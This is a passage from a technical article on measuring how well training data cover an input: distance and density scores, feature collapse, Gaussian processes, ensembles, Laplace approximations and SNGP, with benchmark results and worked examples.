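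A single neighbour counts for more when k is small. If a faulty record placed one training point 0.1 from C, the distance to the nearest neighbour would fall from about 9 to 0.1, but the distance to the tenth would hardly change. A large k can also miss real evidence. If there were five genuine examples close to C, the tenth neighbour would still be more than nine units away. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for materials models, uses the average distance to the 20 or 50 nearest examples. It also includes the local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, so a gap counts for more in a crowded region than in a sparse one.

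The bandwidth of a kernel estimate has a similar effect. With h = 0.3, the density at C is practically zero. With h = 5, it is about a sixteenth of the density at B, because the bumps from the red cloud reach that far. With h = 0.01, many of the small gaps between training points in the middle of the cloud would look empty. Kotelevskii and colleagues choose the bandwidth that gives the most accurate classification of held-out parts of the training data. This is sensible near the data, but there are no examples at C to test the choice there.

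### Why more features need far more data

Density estimates get worse as the number of features grows. Kotelevskii and colleagues prove that their referral rule approaches the best possible one if the bandwidth h shrinks to zero while nhᵈ grows without limit, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of features. This quantity is roughly proportional to the number of examples within one bandwidth of an input. With 1,000 examples, two features and a bandwidth of 0.5, it is 250. Keeping it at 250 with the same bandwidth takes 256,000 examples for ten features and about 262 million for twenty.

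Distances between points become more alike as the number of features grows. If 512 features are independent and Gaussian with unit variance, the distance between two random points is about 32, with a standard deviation of only 1. The nearest of 1,000 training points is typically only about a tenth closer than the average one, so being near a training point is much weaker evidence that the data cover an input.

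Most real data vary mainly in far fewer directions than they have features, which is why nearest neighbours can still work on them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) measured nearest-neighbour distances using the 512 features of a network's last hidden layer, scaled so that each image's feature vector has length 1. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, which requires no foreign examples. On average over five foreign collections, the nearest-neighbour method accepted 29% of the foreign images, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance, but the results varied widely between collections. The Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers, accepting 9% against 28% for nearest neighbours, and worse on photographs of places, accepting 84% against 48%.

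### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

For images, designers usually measure data support with a network's learned features instead of raw pixels. But a classifier learns features that separate its classes, and these may omit what makes an input unusual. In the example, a network can separate the classes with a single feature equal to x₁. B and C then have the same feature value, so every measure of support in that feature space gives them the same score.

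This is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows it with two Gaussian clouds much like those in the example. An unconstrained network mapped the plane onto a single line, and a point from an empty area was mapped to the same place as the training data.

Some models feed a network's features into a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. Their training objective has one term for fitting the labels and another that penalises complexity. Once the fit stops improving, training can still lower the penalty by moving features closer together or onto a line, so the objective encourages this collapse.

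A common score for a detector is the AUROC, the chance that it rates a random foreign input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. Two such models trained on CIFAR-10 had AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.876 when the foreign inputs were images of house numbers, although both classified CIFAR-10 with nearly 94% accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used spectral normalisation to make networks that roughly preserve distances, and with these the AUROCs rose to 0.959 and 0.958. The networks also differed in design, so spectral normalisation may not explain the whole improvement.

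### The skin-lesion audit

Classifiers can also be trained to remove the difference between familiar and foreign inputs. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) audited skin-lesion classifiers trained with labelled images from ISIC 2018, a public collection. The foreign images came from PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone pictures. The classifiers used domain-adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal which collection an image comes from. This training is meant to stop a classifier from relying on differences in camera and site between hospitals' images.

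Tran examined 13 trained networks, each with 16 lesion features. An additional penalty, set to a strength of 0, 1 or 5, separates lesion features from context features. He scored 5,067 familiar test images and 2,298 foreign ones with each network, using eight methods, five of them based on distance.

| Method | Average AUROC over 13 networks |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.402 |
| Angle to the nearest class centre | 0.418 |
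| Nearest neighbour | 0.424 |
| Tenth nearest neighbour | 0.414 |
| 50th nearest neighbour | 0.411 |
| Kernel density | 0.417 |
| Energy (from the class scores) | 0.447 |
| Virtual-logit matching (features and class scores) | 0.387 |

All eight did worse than guessing, because the foreign images tended to lie closer to the training data than the familiar test images did. In the networks without the additional penalty, for example, the median squared Mahalanobis distance was 13.5 for familiar images and 8.6 for foreign ones. Strengthening the penalty changed the shape of the feature space considerably, raising the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class variance from about 76 to about 5,330, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance stayed close to 0.4.

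The features still contained information about the source. Tran trained three simple classifiers on the same 16 features to tell the two collections apart, and they reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81. But this training required labelled examples from both collections, and a designer has none from a source that nobody anticipated.

The training was designed to make this particular foreign collection indistinguishable, so the audit is a hard case and doesn't show how distance measures perform on other foreign images. An ordinary network trained without this objective had an average AUROC of 0.828 across the five distance methods, but it was a single network with 2,048 features and a different design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the objective. The audit also did not test whether the distances separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Treating smartphone pictures as familiar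 would be reasonable if the training made the classifier accurate on them, but otherwise none of these distances would indicate that its predictions were unreliable.

### Better distances between features

The Mahalanobis distance works better on many networks if all feature vectors are first scaled to the same length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths of feature vectors vary much more than the Gaussian model behind the distance assumes. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they resembled the training data. Plain images, such as a single block of colour, often produce short vectors, so the detector missed some of the foreign inputs that should have been easiest to catch.

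Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before computing the class centres, the covariance matrix and the distances. They tested 44 ImageNet networks on five collections of unfamiliar images, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. Dividing by length reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for nearest neighbours. It helped 41 of the 44 networks, and two of the three exceptions already had feature lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts. In a test on 17 kinds of artificial image, such as noise, one network accepted more than a tenth of the images for 14 kinds before the change and for none after it.

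The ranking of methods isn't settled. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that nearest neighbours beat a Mahalanobis method on last-layer features, both for inputs that resemble the training data and for those that do not. In the tests by Müller and Hein, the Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on average, even without the change. The length of a feature vector doesn't work as a warning sign by itself, since its average AUROC in *MOOD* was 0.500, the same as chance.

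It is also unclear whether designers should train networks to form tighter clusters. Sun and colleagues found that when training pulled images of the same class together, the share of foreign images that the nearest-neighbour method accepted fell from 29% to 11%. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, used a different method to tighten the clusters around each class centre, and the average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937, although the classifier became more accurate. Ray's study was small, tested only one network design, and used images from one of the foreign test collections to tune the detector. The two results suggest that the effect depends on how training tightens the clusters and what information it discards.

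Inputs from outside the known classes are still hardest to detect when they resemble the training data. For one network, using the improved distance of Müller and Hein led to accepting 1.6% of the images from a nature collection but 62% of those from a collection designed to be difficult. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) explains that inputs close to the training data activate the features of a known class much as familiar inputs do, while more distant ones activate fewer of those features.

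### Why a foreign image can have a high likelihood

A generative model learns the probability density of its inputs, but that density can be a misleading measure of how well the training data cover an input. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports an example from a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and images of house numbers, from a different dataset, averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 pixel values in an image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house-number image a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test photograph.

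Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with three types of generative model and several pairs of datasets. Averaging five models did not remove it. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension (fewer bits mean higher likelihood).

They explain the result by comparing pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside" the training distribution. A Gaussian example shows how lower variance raises the density. Suppose each of 3,072 features has a mean of 0 in both data sets, with a standard deviation of 1 in the training data and 0.5 in the foreign data. The log-density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared features. That sum averages 3,072 for training inputs and 768 for foreign ones, so the log-density of foreign inputs is higher by 1,152 on average.

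The density is highest at the centre, but in 3072 dimensions the region near the centre has so little volume that almost no training examples lie there. Nearly all of them are about √3072 ≈ 55 units from the centre, while the foreign inputs are about 28 units from it. One proposed fix is a typicality test, which accepts an input only if its log-density is close to the average for the training distribution. In this calculation, the test would reject the foreign inputs.

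### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, identify a problem that would remain even if a designer knew the density exactly. Density is probability per unit of volume, so stretching part of the space lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density. For a single variable and an increasing function f, the density of f(x) is

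p(x) / f′(x)

where f′ is the slope of f. Now let f be the variable's own cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of the distribution that lies below x. Its slope is p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. No information is lost, because one can convert every value back, but density can no longer tell common values from rare ones. A typicality test fails too, since every input has exactly the average log-density.

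In the example, this change moves a height of 0 to 0.5 and a height of 12 to about 2 × 10⁻³³ below 1. A training point at a height of 3 moves to 0.9987, so C, which was nine units above that point, is now only about 0.001 above it. The change therefore affects distances between neighbours as well as densities.

Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density, including the reverse of the original. They acknowledge that designers rarely choose coordinates to mislead a detector, but cameras and image processing transform the data in ways that nobody chose with detection in mind. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a worked example in which a change of coordinates moves the anomalies to where the density is high, so a search for low density misses them.

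Some measures do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but they require the designer to make an assumption explicit. One is the ratio of the training density to a density for foreign inputs. Changing the coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same, but the designer must first say what foreign inputs are likely to look like. Another is the probability of falling into a given box, which stays the same if the box is transformed along with the data. Here the assumption is the choice of boxes.

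## Training models whose uncertainty grows away from their data

A model can be trained so that its own uncertainty is high where it has few examples, whereas separately measuring how much training data lies near an input leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged. Four families of methods are used for this purpose, namely Gaussian processes, ensembles, Laplace approximations, and spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes. They differ in how much computation they need and in how reliably their uncertainty rises with distance from the data.

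### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts with a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, the function's value at each input has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where s² is the prior variance and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the covariance fades with distance. Nearby inputs therefore have similar values, while inputs many length scales apart have almost independent ones.

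Training conditions this distribution on the labels. The variance that remains at x is

v(x) = s² − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x

Here k_x lists the covariances between x and each training input, K contains the covariances among the training inputs, σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is how much the data reduce the prior variance. It can't exceed ‖k_x‖²/σ², because no eigenvalue of K + σ²I is below σ². Far from the data, every entry of k_x is close to zero, so the term approaches zero and the variance approaches s². The predicted value approaches 0 for the same reason, like the scores of a radial basis function network.

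In the running example, if blue is coded as −1 and red as 1, and s², ℓ and σ² are all 1, the variance is about 0.01 at B and 0.02 at A. C is about nine units from the nearest training point, so the data reduce the variance there by at most 1,000 × e⁻⁸¹, or 7 × 10⁻³³, and it stays at 1, as it does at D. The predicted value is near 1 at B and near 0 at A, C and D, but the variance separates A, where the data show that the classes mix, from C and D, where there are no data.

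The formula for v(x) does not include the labels, so with a fixed kernel the posterior variance measures data support. Like other such measures, it depends on the choice of scale. With a length scale of 10, the variance at C would be only about 0.4. Many designers fit a separate length scale for each feature. These length scales, like the random-forest weights, would tend to discount height, so C would look almost as well supported as B.

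For classification, the Gaussian usually describes the score gap, and the designer has to turn it into a probability. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, build on a classical approximation for two classes. If the gap has mean μ and variance v, the average probability is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−m)), with m = μ / √(1 + πv/8)

Greater variance moves the probability towards 0.5. At a mean gap of 4.5, as at B and C, a standard deviation of 2.85 lowers the confidence from 0.989 to 0.9. With many classes, designers usually average the softmax over random samples from the Gaussian. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy this way grows in proportion to the number of classes. They replace the softmax with functions whose average has a closed form.

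The main obstacle to using exact Gaussian processes is the size of the training set. The time needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of examples, and the memory needed to store the matrix K grows with the square. A thousand examples are easy to handle, but for a million, K alone fills about 8 terabytes. Sparse versions summarise the data with a few hundred representative points.

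### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks that a designer trains on the same data from different random starting weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities, and disagreement among the members serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A common measure is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

where H is the entropy. With two classes, it ranges from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for even odds.

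Suppose half the members give red a probability of 0.989 at C and the other half give it 0.011. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each member's entropy is 0.09 bits. The difference, 0.91 bits, is the epistemic part. If every member gives red a probability of 0.574 at A, the average has almost the same entropy, 0.98 bits, but the epistemic part is zero.

Fitting the labels makes the members agree near the training data, but nothing in the training makes them disagree elsewhere. If the members are linear classifiers fitted by logistic regression, they all end up with the same line, because that problem has a single best solution. Disagreement is then zero everywhere, including at C. Neural networks have many good solutions, but they share an inductive bias. If their outputs all move towards the same constant on unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues often observed, disagreement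 can shrink with distance from the data.

Ensembles nevertheless do well in practice. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) attribute this to separate training runs finding distinct solutions. Ensembles commonly have five members, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Variants that need less computation tend to lose the diversity that makes ensembles useful. In BatchEnsemble, for example, the members share a set of weights with small individual adjustments, and recent work cited in the survey found that they compute almost the same function. Monte Carlo dropout makes repeated predictions with one network while randomly switching off some of its units. According to the survey, it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

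### Last-layer Laplace approximations

A last-layer Laplace approximation adds uncertainty estimates to a trained network. It keeps the earlier layers fixed and treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. The trained weights sit at a peak of the function that measures how well weights fit the data, and the method approximates the logarithm of this function by a quadratic around that peak. The sharper the peak, the more tightly the data constrain the weights and the smaller their variance.

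For two classes, the result is a Gaussian distribution over the weights with covariance

S = (λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) hᵢhᵢᵀ)⁻¹

where hᵢ holds the features of training example i, pᵢ is its predicted probability of red, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. At an input with features h, the score gap has variance hᵀSh.

In the running example, the features are the two coordinates and a constant. With a negligible penalty and 1,000 training points, the variance of the score gap comes to about

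(1 + x₂²)/49 + x₁²/21

The table compares this method with the Gaussian process, using the approximation above to compute the averaged confidence.

| Input | Softmax confidence | Gaussian process variance | Laplace standard deviation of the score gap | Laplace confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.574 | about 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.574 |
| B | 0.989 | about 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.988 |
| C | 0.989 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.954 |
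| D | almost exactly 1 | 1 | 2.6 | almost exactly 1 |

The Laplace uncertainty rises with distance, but C and D still pass a confidence threshold of 0.9. Straight up from B, the mean gap stays at 4.5 while its standard deviation grows, so confidence eventually falls toward 0.5, but it drops below 0.9 only at a height of about 20. At D, the gap has grown to 36, about 14 times its standard deviation. A later section uses this ratio of margin to uncertainty to draw a trusted region. Farther out in the same direction, the gap and its standard deviation grow in proportion, so confidence levels off just below 1.

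Like the earlier calculation with fitted lines, this one does not account for curved boundaries. Last-layer methods for neural networks have a similar limitation. Gillis and Trappenberg say these methods measurably reduce the overconfidence of ReLU networks but do not account for uncertainty about the features. Feature collapse therefore affects these methods too.

### SNGP step by step

A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) addresses both weaknesses. It constrains the network so that distant inputs get distant features, and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

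1. **Limit how far each layer can stretch distances.** The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. After each training update, the method estimates this factor and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, shrinks the whole matrix until it equals c. If the factor is 4 and the limit is 0.5, every weight shrinks to an eighth.

2. **Use residual connections to keep inputs apart.** A residual block adds a correction g(h) to its input h instead of replacing it. If g changes by at most L times the change in h, the distance between two inputs changes by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. With L below 1, the block cannot map two different inputs to the same place. Spectral normalisation keeps L small, and the residual connection supplies the lower limit.

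3. **Turn the features into waves.** The method computes φ(h) = √(2/M) cos(Ωh + b), where M is the number of waves and Ω and b contain fixed random numbers. The inner product of two such vectors approximates the kernel of a Gaussian process, so inputs with distant features have nearly unrelated vectors.

4. **Train the network and the output weights together.** The class scores are weighted sums of the entries of φ. Since cosines stay between −1 and 1, the scores cannot grow without limit as they do in a ReLU network.

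5. **Compute the covariance of the output weights.** This is a Laplace approximation with φ in place of h. Far from the training features, φ points in directions that the data hardly constrain, so the variance φᵀSφ approaches 1/λ, its value before training.

6. **Average the class probabilities over the resulting Gaussian**, either by sampling or with a closed-form approximation.

The guarantee about distances can be weak. With L = 0.5, four blocks can shrink a distance to a sixteenth of its original size, so C could end up about half a unit from the nearest training point. If L can exceed 1, the distance has no guaranteed lower limit. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) set the limit on the spectral norm to 6 in *probly*, a software package and benchmark, so spectral normalisation did not guarantee that their networks preserved distances.

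### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Most tests of epistemic uncertainty check whether it detects wrong predictions or inputs unlike the training data, because nobody knows the correct uncertainty for real data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoid this problem by keeping the inputs from 13 real datasets and generating the targets from a function drawn from a known distribution. Conditioning that distribution on the training sample shows exactly which functions remain plausible and how much they differ at each input.

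Their main measure of epistemic uncertainty is the expected squared difference between the model's prediction a(x) and the true function f(x), given the training data. It splits into two parts:

variance of f(x) + (mean of f(x) − a(x))²

The variance measures how much the plausible functions differ. The other part measures the model's error in finding their average. A model too rigid to fit the data can have a small internal spread and still make large errors, which only the other part captures.

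Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods on 312 tasks, with ten random seeds each. The tasks differed in dataset, type of function, noise and how well the training sample covered the inputs. For each method, they computed the rank correlation between its estimated epistemic uncertainty and the true value. Average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. A sparse Gaussian process and a version of SNGP did best. Evidential networks, in which a single network directly outputs the parameters of a distribution over predictions, were among the worst.

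The ranking of methods changed little with the type of function. Methods did somewhat better when their assumptions matched the function type, but the top three and bottom two stayed the same. All 17 methods' uncertainty tracked the spread of plausible functions better than it tracked the full measure, so it largely did not reflect the methods' own systematic errors.

The comparison puts ensembles at a disadvantage because they had ten members, and the variance of ten predictions is a noisy estimate. Wizgall and colleagues calculate that this noise alone limits the rank correlation to about 0.7. The limit is 0.97 for methods that can draw 128 predictions with little compute.

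SNGP reached a correlation of 0.65, against 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but does not constrain them. The two methods also construct the Gaussian process differently, so Wizgall and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which they retrained eight other neural-network methods with spectral normalisation and, for comparison, with a strong penalty on large weights.

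Spectral normalisation improved the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, including a Laplace approximation. The penalty improved it by at most about half as much. For the Laplace approximation and a related method, the gain was larger where spectral normalisation had done more to preserve distances. Spectral normalisation did not help ensembles or dropout, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions, and it made one method worse. Without it, deeper networks preserved distances less well than shallower ones, although none had more than four residual blocks.

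The benchmark covers only regression, in which the model predicts a number. A classifier also turns its score into a class, and the same uncertainty about the score matters much more near the decision boundary than far from it. The correlations therefore do not show how well these methods would work for deciding which class predictions to accept.

### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also used the benchmark to test the common shortcut of judging epistemic uncertainty by how well it detects foreign inputs. They trained models on white wines, each described by eleven chemical measurements such as acidity and sulphur dioxide. They checked whether the models were more uncertain about red wines than about white wines kept out of training.

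Most red wines are far from the white ones, so a second test kept equal numbers of red and white wines in each range of Mahalanobis distance from the white training data. This left about 134 wines of each colour and meant that distance could not help tell them apart. The table gives the AUROC for each test, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

| Score | All wines | After matching distance |
|---|---|---|
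| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Average distance to ten nearest neighbours | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On all wines, the Gaussian process did no better than plain distance. After matching, it did barely better than chance, although a classifier could still tell red wines from white. The remaining red wines had unusual combinations of measurements, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity, but some white wines were just as distant. Distance reduces eleven measurements to one number, which does not show the direction in which a wine is unusual. The classifier could use that direction because its training data included red wines.

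A model can have a low AUROC here without being at fault, however, because even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would separate the two colours poorly. For targets that came from a Gaussian process, Wizgall and colleagues could compute the true variance of the plausible functions. This variance averaged 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the white ones, but it separated the colours with an AUROC of only 0.643. A wine from a different source than the training data can still lie in a region where those data determine the answer fairly well.

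The ensemble scored 0.645 on those tasks, close to the true variance. SNGP gave the matched red wines slightly lower uncertainty than the white ones. But when Wizgall and colleagues controlled for distance, SNGP's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.76 with the true variance, against 0.37 for the ensemble's. The ensemble detected the unfamiliar combinations but was worse at ranking individual wines. These results come from one change of source and a small matched sample, so the size of the differences may not carry over to other data.

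### Image classification

In the probly benchmark, Hofman and colleagues compared methods on classification, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with three runs per method. They measured selective prediction by referring the most uncertain images first and averaging the accuracy on the rest over all referral rates. They also measured how well epistemic uncertainty separates familiar images from foreign ones, including "near" foreign images, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which do not. Higher values are better in every column of the table.

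| Method | ImageNet: selective | Near | Far | CIFAR-10: selective | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
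| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

Temperature scaling is another name for rescaling the softmax. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) trains one network with spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian per class to the network's features to estimate their density.

Only the ensemble beat the ordinary network in all six columns, and SNGP was worse than the ordinary network in all six. The ensemble's advantage on ImageNet was modest, and temperature scaling, which takes almost no computation, did slightly better than the ensemble on near images. Laplace helped detect foreign images on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. DDU did well except on near ImageNet images.

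SNGP's poor results came from very different conditions than the regression benchmark, so they may not contradict it. Wizgall and colleagues used small networks on tables of numbers and tuned their settings. Hofman and colleagues started their ImageNet networks from existing weights and used a loose limit on the spectral norm. Their settings did not suit SNGP on at least one task. On a dataset of measurements of capital letters, the SNGP classifier averaged 28.6% accuracy as the training set grew, while an ordinary network with randomly chosen training examples averaged 93.4%. These results therefore show that SNGP can fail without careful tuning, but not that it must fail on images.

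Results also depend on the formula that turns a set of predictions into an uncertainty score. When Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with a score based on whether the sampled predictions differ in their top class, SNGP's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 fell from 0.847 to 0.563. SNGP's sampled predictions rarely differed in this way, so the new score was zero for most images. The ensemble's AUROC fell less, from 0.901 to 0.799.

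### Costs and choice of method

Gillis and Trappenberg rate how well methods detect foreign inputs compared with ordinary softmax confidence and ensembles. Their ratings are qualitative and based on studies that used different networks and datasets. The rating for SNGP comes mainly from the paper that introduced it, and the probly results are much less favourable. The table adds the approximate computing resources each method needs, in multiples of one ordinary network where possible.

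| Method | Training | Each prediction | Survey rating | When distance raises uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | Cube of the number of examples | Square of the number of examples | Not rated | When the kernel fades with distance |
| Ensemble of M networks | M | M | High | Often, but without a guarantee |
| Last-layer Laplace | No retraining | About 1 | Low | When the features differ, though the margin may grow too |
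| SNGP | Slightly more than 1 | About 1 | Medium to high | When the features preserve distance |
| DDU | Slightly more than 1 | About 1 | High | When the features preserve distance |

In the probly benchmark, training took about 3 hours for a single ImageNet network and 25 hours for an ensemble, each on one graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, a single network took 30 minutes and an ensemble took 5 hours. Training time matters most for very large models, where even a second training run may be impractical.

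A Gaussian process is a good first choice for a table with up to a few thousand examples and a modest number of features. Its variance has an explicit formula, and the designer can inspect the length scales to see which features the model treats as irrelevant. If a feature could matter outside the range of the data, the designer can limit that feature's length scale. A sparse version extends the method to larger tables and did as well as any other method in the regression benchmark.

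For image classifiers and other large networks, an ensemble is the safest choice if there is enough compute for five or ten training runs. It was the most consistent method in the probly benchmark, and Hofman and colleagues recommend it to users who need one method for several tasks. Part of its advantage may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. The survey also cites evidence that calibrating the individual networks narrows the gap, so a single calibrated network is the right baseline for judging whether an ensemble is worth the extra compute.

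Hofman and colleagues suggest DDU when predictions must be fast or only one training run is feasible. SNGP is a reasonable alternative for regression on tabular data, where the evidence for it is strongest, but on images it needs careful tuning and a comparison with an ordinary network. A last-layer Laplace approximation suits a network that the designer cannot retrain. It takes little computation, but the calculation for C and D shows that it can leave confidence high far from the data, so it needs a separate check that there is training data near the input. Evidential networks are probably best avoided because they did poorly in both benchmarks.

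The wine experiment is a reason to combine methods when missing an unfamiliar input would have serious consequences. A Gaussian process or a distance score detects inputs far from the training data, and an ensemble can detect some unfamiliar combinations of feature values that are closer to it.

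## Drawing a trusted region from the ratio of margin to uncertainty

A Gaussian process or a last-layer Laplace approximation gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the score gap at each input. The ratio |μ|/σ expresses the margin in units of uncertainty. A system can accept the inputs where this ratio is above a cutoff and refer the rest.

### The chance that the score has the wrong sign

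In the running example, the classifier predicts red when μ is positive. The model treats the true gap as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The prediction is on the wrong side of the true boundary if the true gap and μ have opposite signs. For that, the true gap has to be more than |μ|/σ standard deviations from its mean, in the direction of zero. The probability of a wrong sign is therefore

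Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. This probability is 50% at a ratio of 0, 16% at 1, 2.3% at 2 and 0.13% at 3. Doubling every score doubles both μ and σ, so the ratio does not depend on the scale of the weights as the score margin does.

B and C both have a mean gap of 4.5. Suppose a model that allows for curved boundaries gives a standard deviation of 1 at B and 10 at C.

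| Input | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Ratio | Chance of a wrong sign | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.000003 | 0.98 |
| C | 4.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The last column averages the softmax confidence over the Gaussian, using the approximation from the previous section. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it by replacing the softmax curve with Φ(λa), where a is the gap, because the average of Φ(λa) over a Gaussian has a closed form. With λ² = π/8, the two curves have the same slope at the decision boundary. The average is then

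Φ(μ / √(σ² + 8/π))

and converting back to the softmax curve gives the earlier formula. The averaged confidence therefore also depends on a ratio, but with an extra 8/π, or about 2.5, in the variance. This extra term reflects the overlap of the classes, which remains even when σ is zero.

The overlap matters at A, where the Laplace approximation gives a mean gap of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The ratio is 2.1, so the chance of a wrong sign is only 1.9%. The model correctly identifies red as the more common class there with near certainty, but 43% of the inputs are still blue. A high ratio is therefore evidence that the prediction is the best one available, but not that it is correct.

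### The shape of the region

We can draw these regions exactly using the linear classifier's Laplace variances. Each rule refers inputs that fall in a strip around the line x₁ = 0. The table shows how far from the line an input must be for the system to accept it.

| Acceptance rule | At height 0 | At height 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of at least 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Ratio of at least 2 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
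| Averaged confidence of at least 0.9 | 0.74 | 1.08 |

The ratio produces a strip that is very narrow among the data and widens above them. The averaged confidence does the same but also refers inputs where the classes overlap. C is 1.5 from the line, so all three rules still accept it. The linear model's standard deviation at C is about 1.75, far below the 10 in the worked example.

The ratio does not always fall with distance. In a ReLU network with a Gaussian distribution over the weights, as in the linear classifier, the mean gap and its standard deviation eventually grow in proportion. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that the averaged confidence then stays below a fixed limit instead of approaching 1. The limit can still be high; if the ratio settles at 2, the averaged confidence settles at about 0.96. Confidence falls towards 0.5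 only if the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) adds infinitely many features to deal with the remaining overconfidence.

### Precedents in engineering

Structural engineers describe a structure by a limit-state function g, which is positive when the structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) defines the reliability index as −Φ⁻¹(P), where P is the failure probability. If g is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the index equals μ/σ. Suppose a beam's strength averages 300 units with a standard deviation of 30, and its load averages 200 with a standard deviation of 40. If the two are independent and Gaussian, then g, the strength minus the load, averages 100 with a standard deviation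 of 50. The index is 2 and the failure probability is 2.3%. Halving both standard deviations raises the index to 4 and lowers the failure probability to 0.003%, although the safety factor is still 1.5 and the safety margin is still 100.

The uncertainty in this example comes from variation in materials and loads. Active-learning Kriging uses the same ratio for ignorance about g itself. Kriging is another name for Gaussian-process regression, and engineers use it when each evaluation of g takes a long computer simulation. The best-known version is the method of Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*:

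1. Draw a large random population of possible inputs, and run the simulation on a few of them.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results, and compute U = |μ|/σ for every input in the population.
3. Run the simulation on the input with the smallest U, then fit the process again.
4. Stop when U is at least 2 everywhere. The share of inputs with a negative mean is the estimated failure probability.

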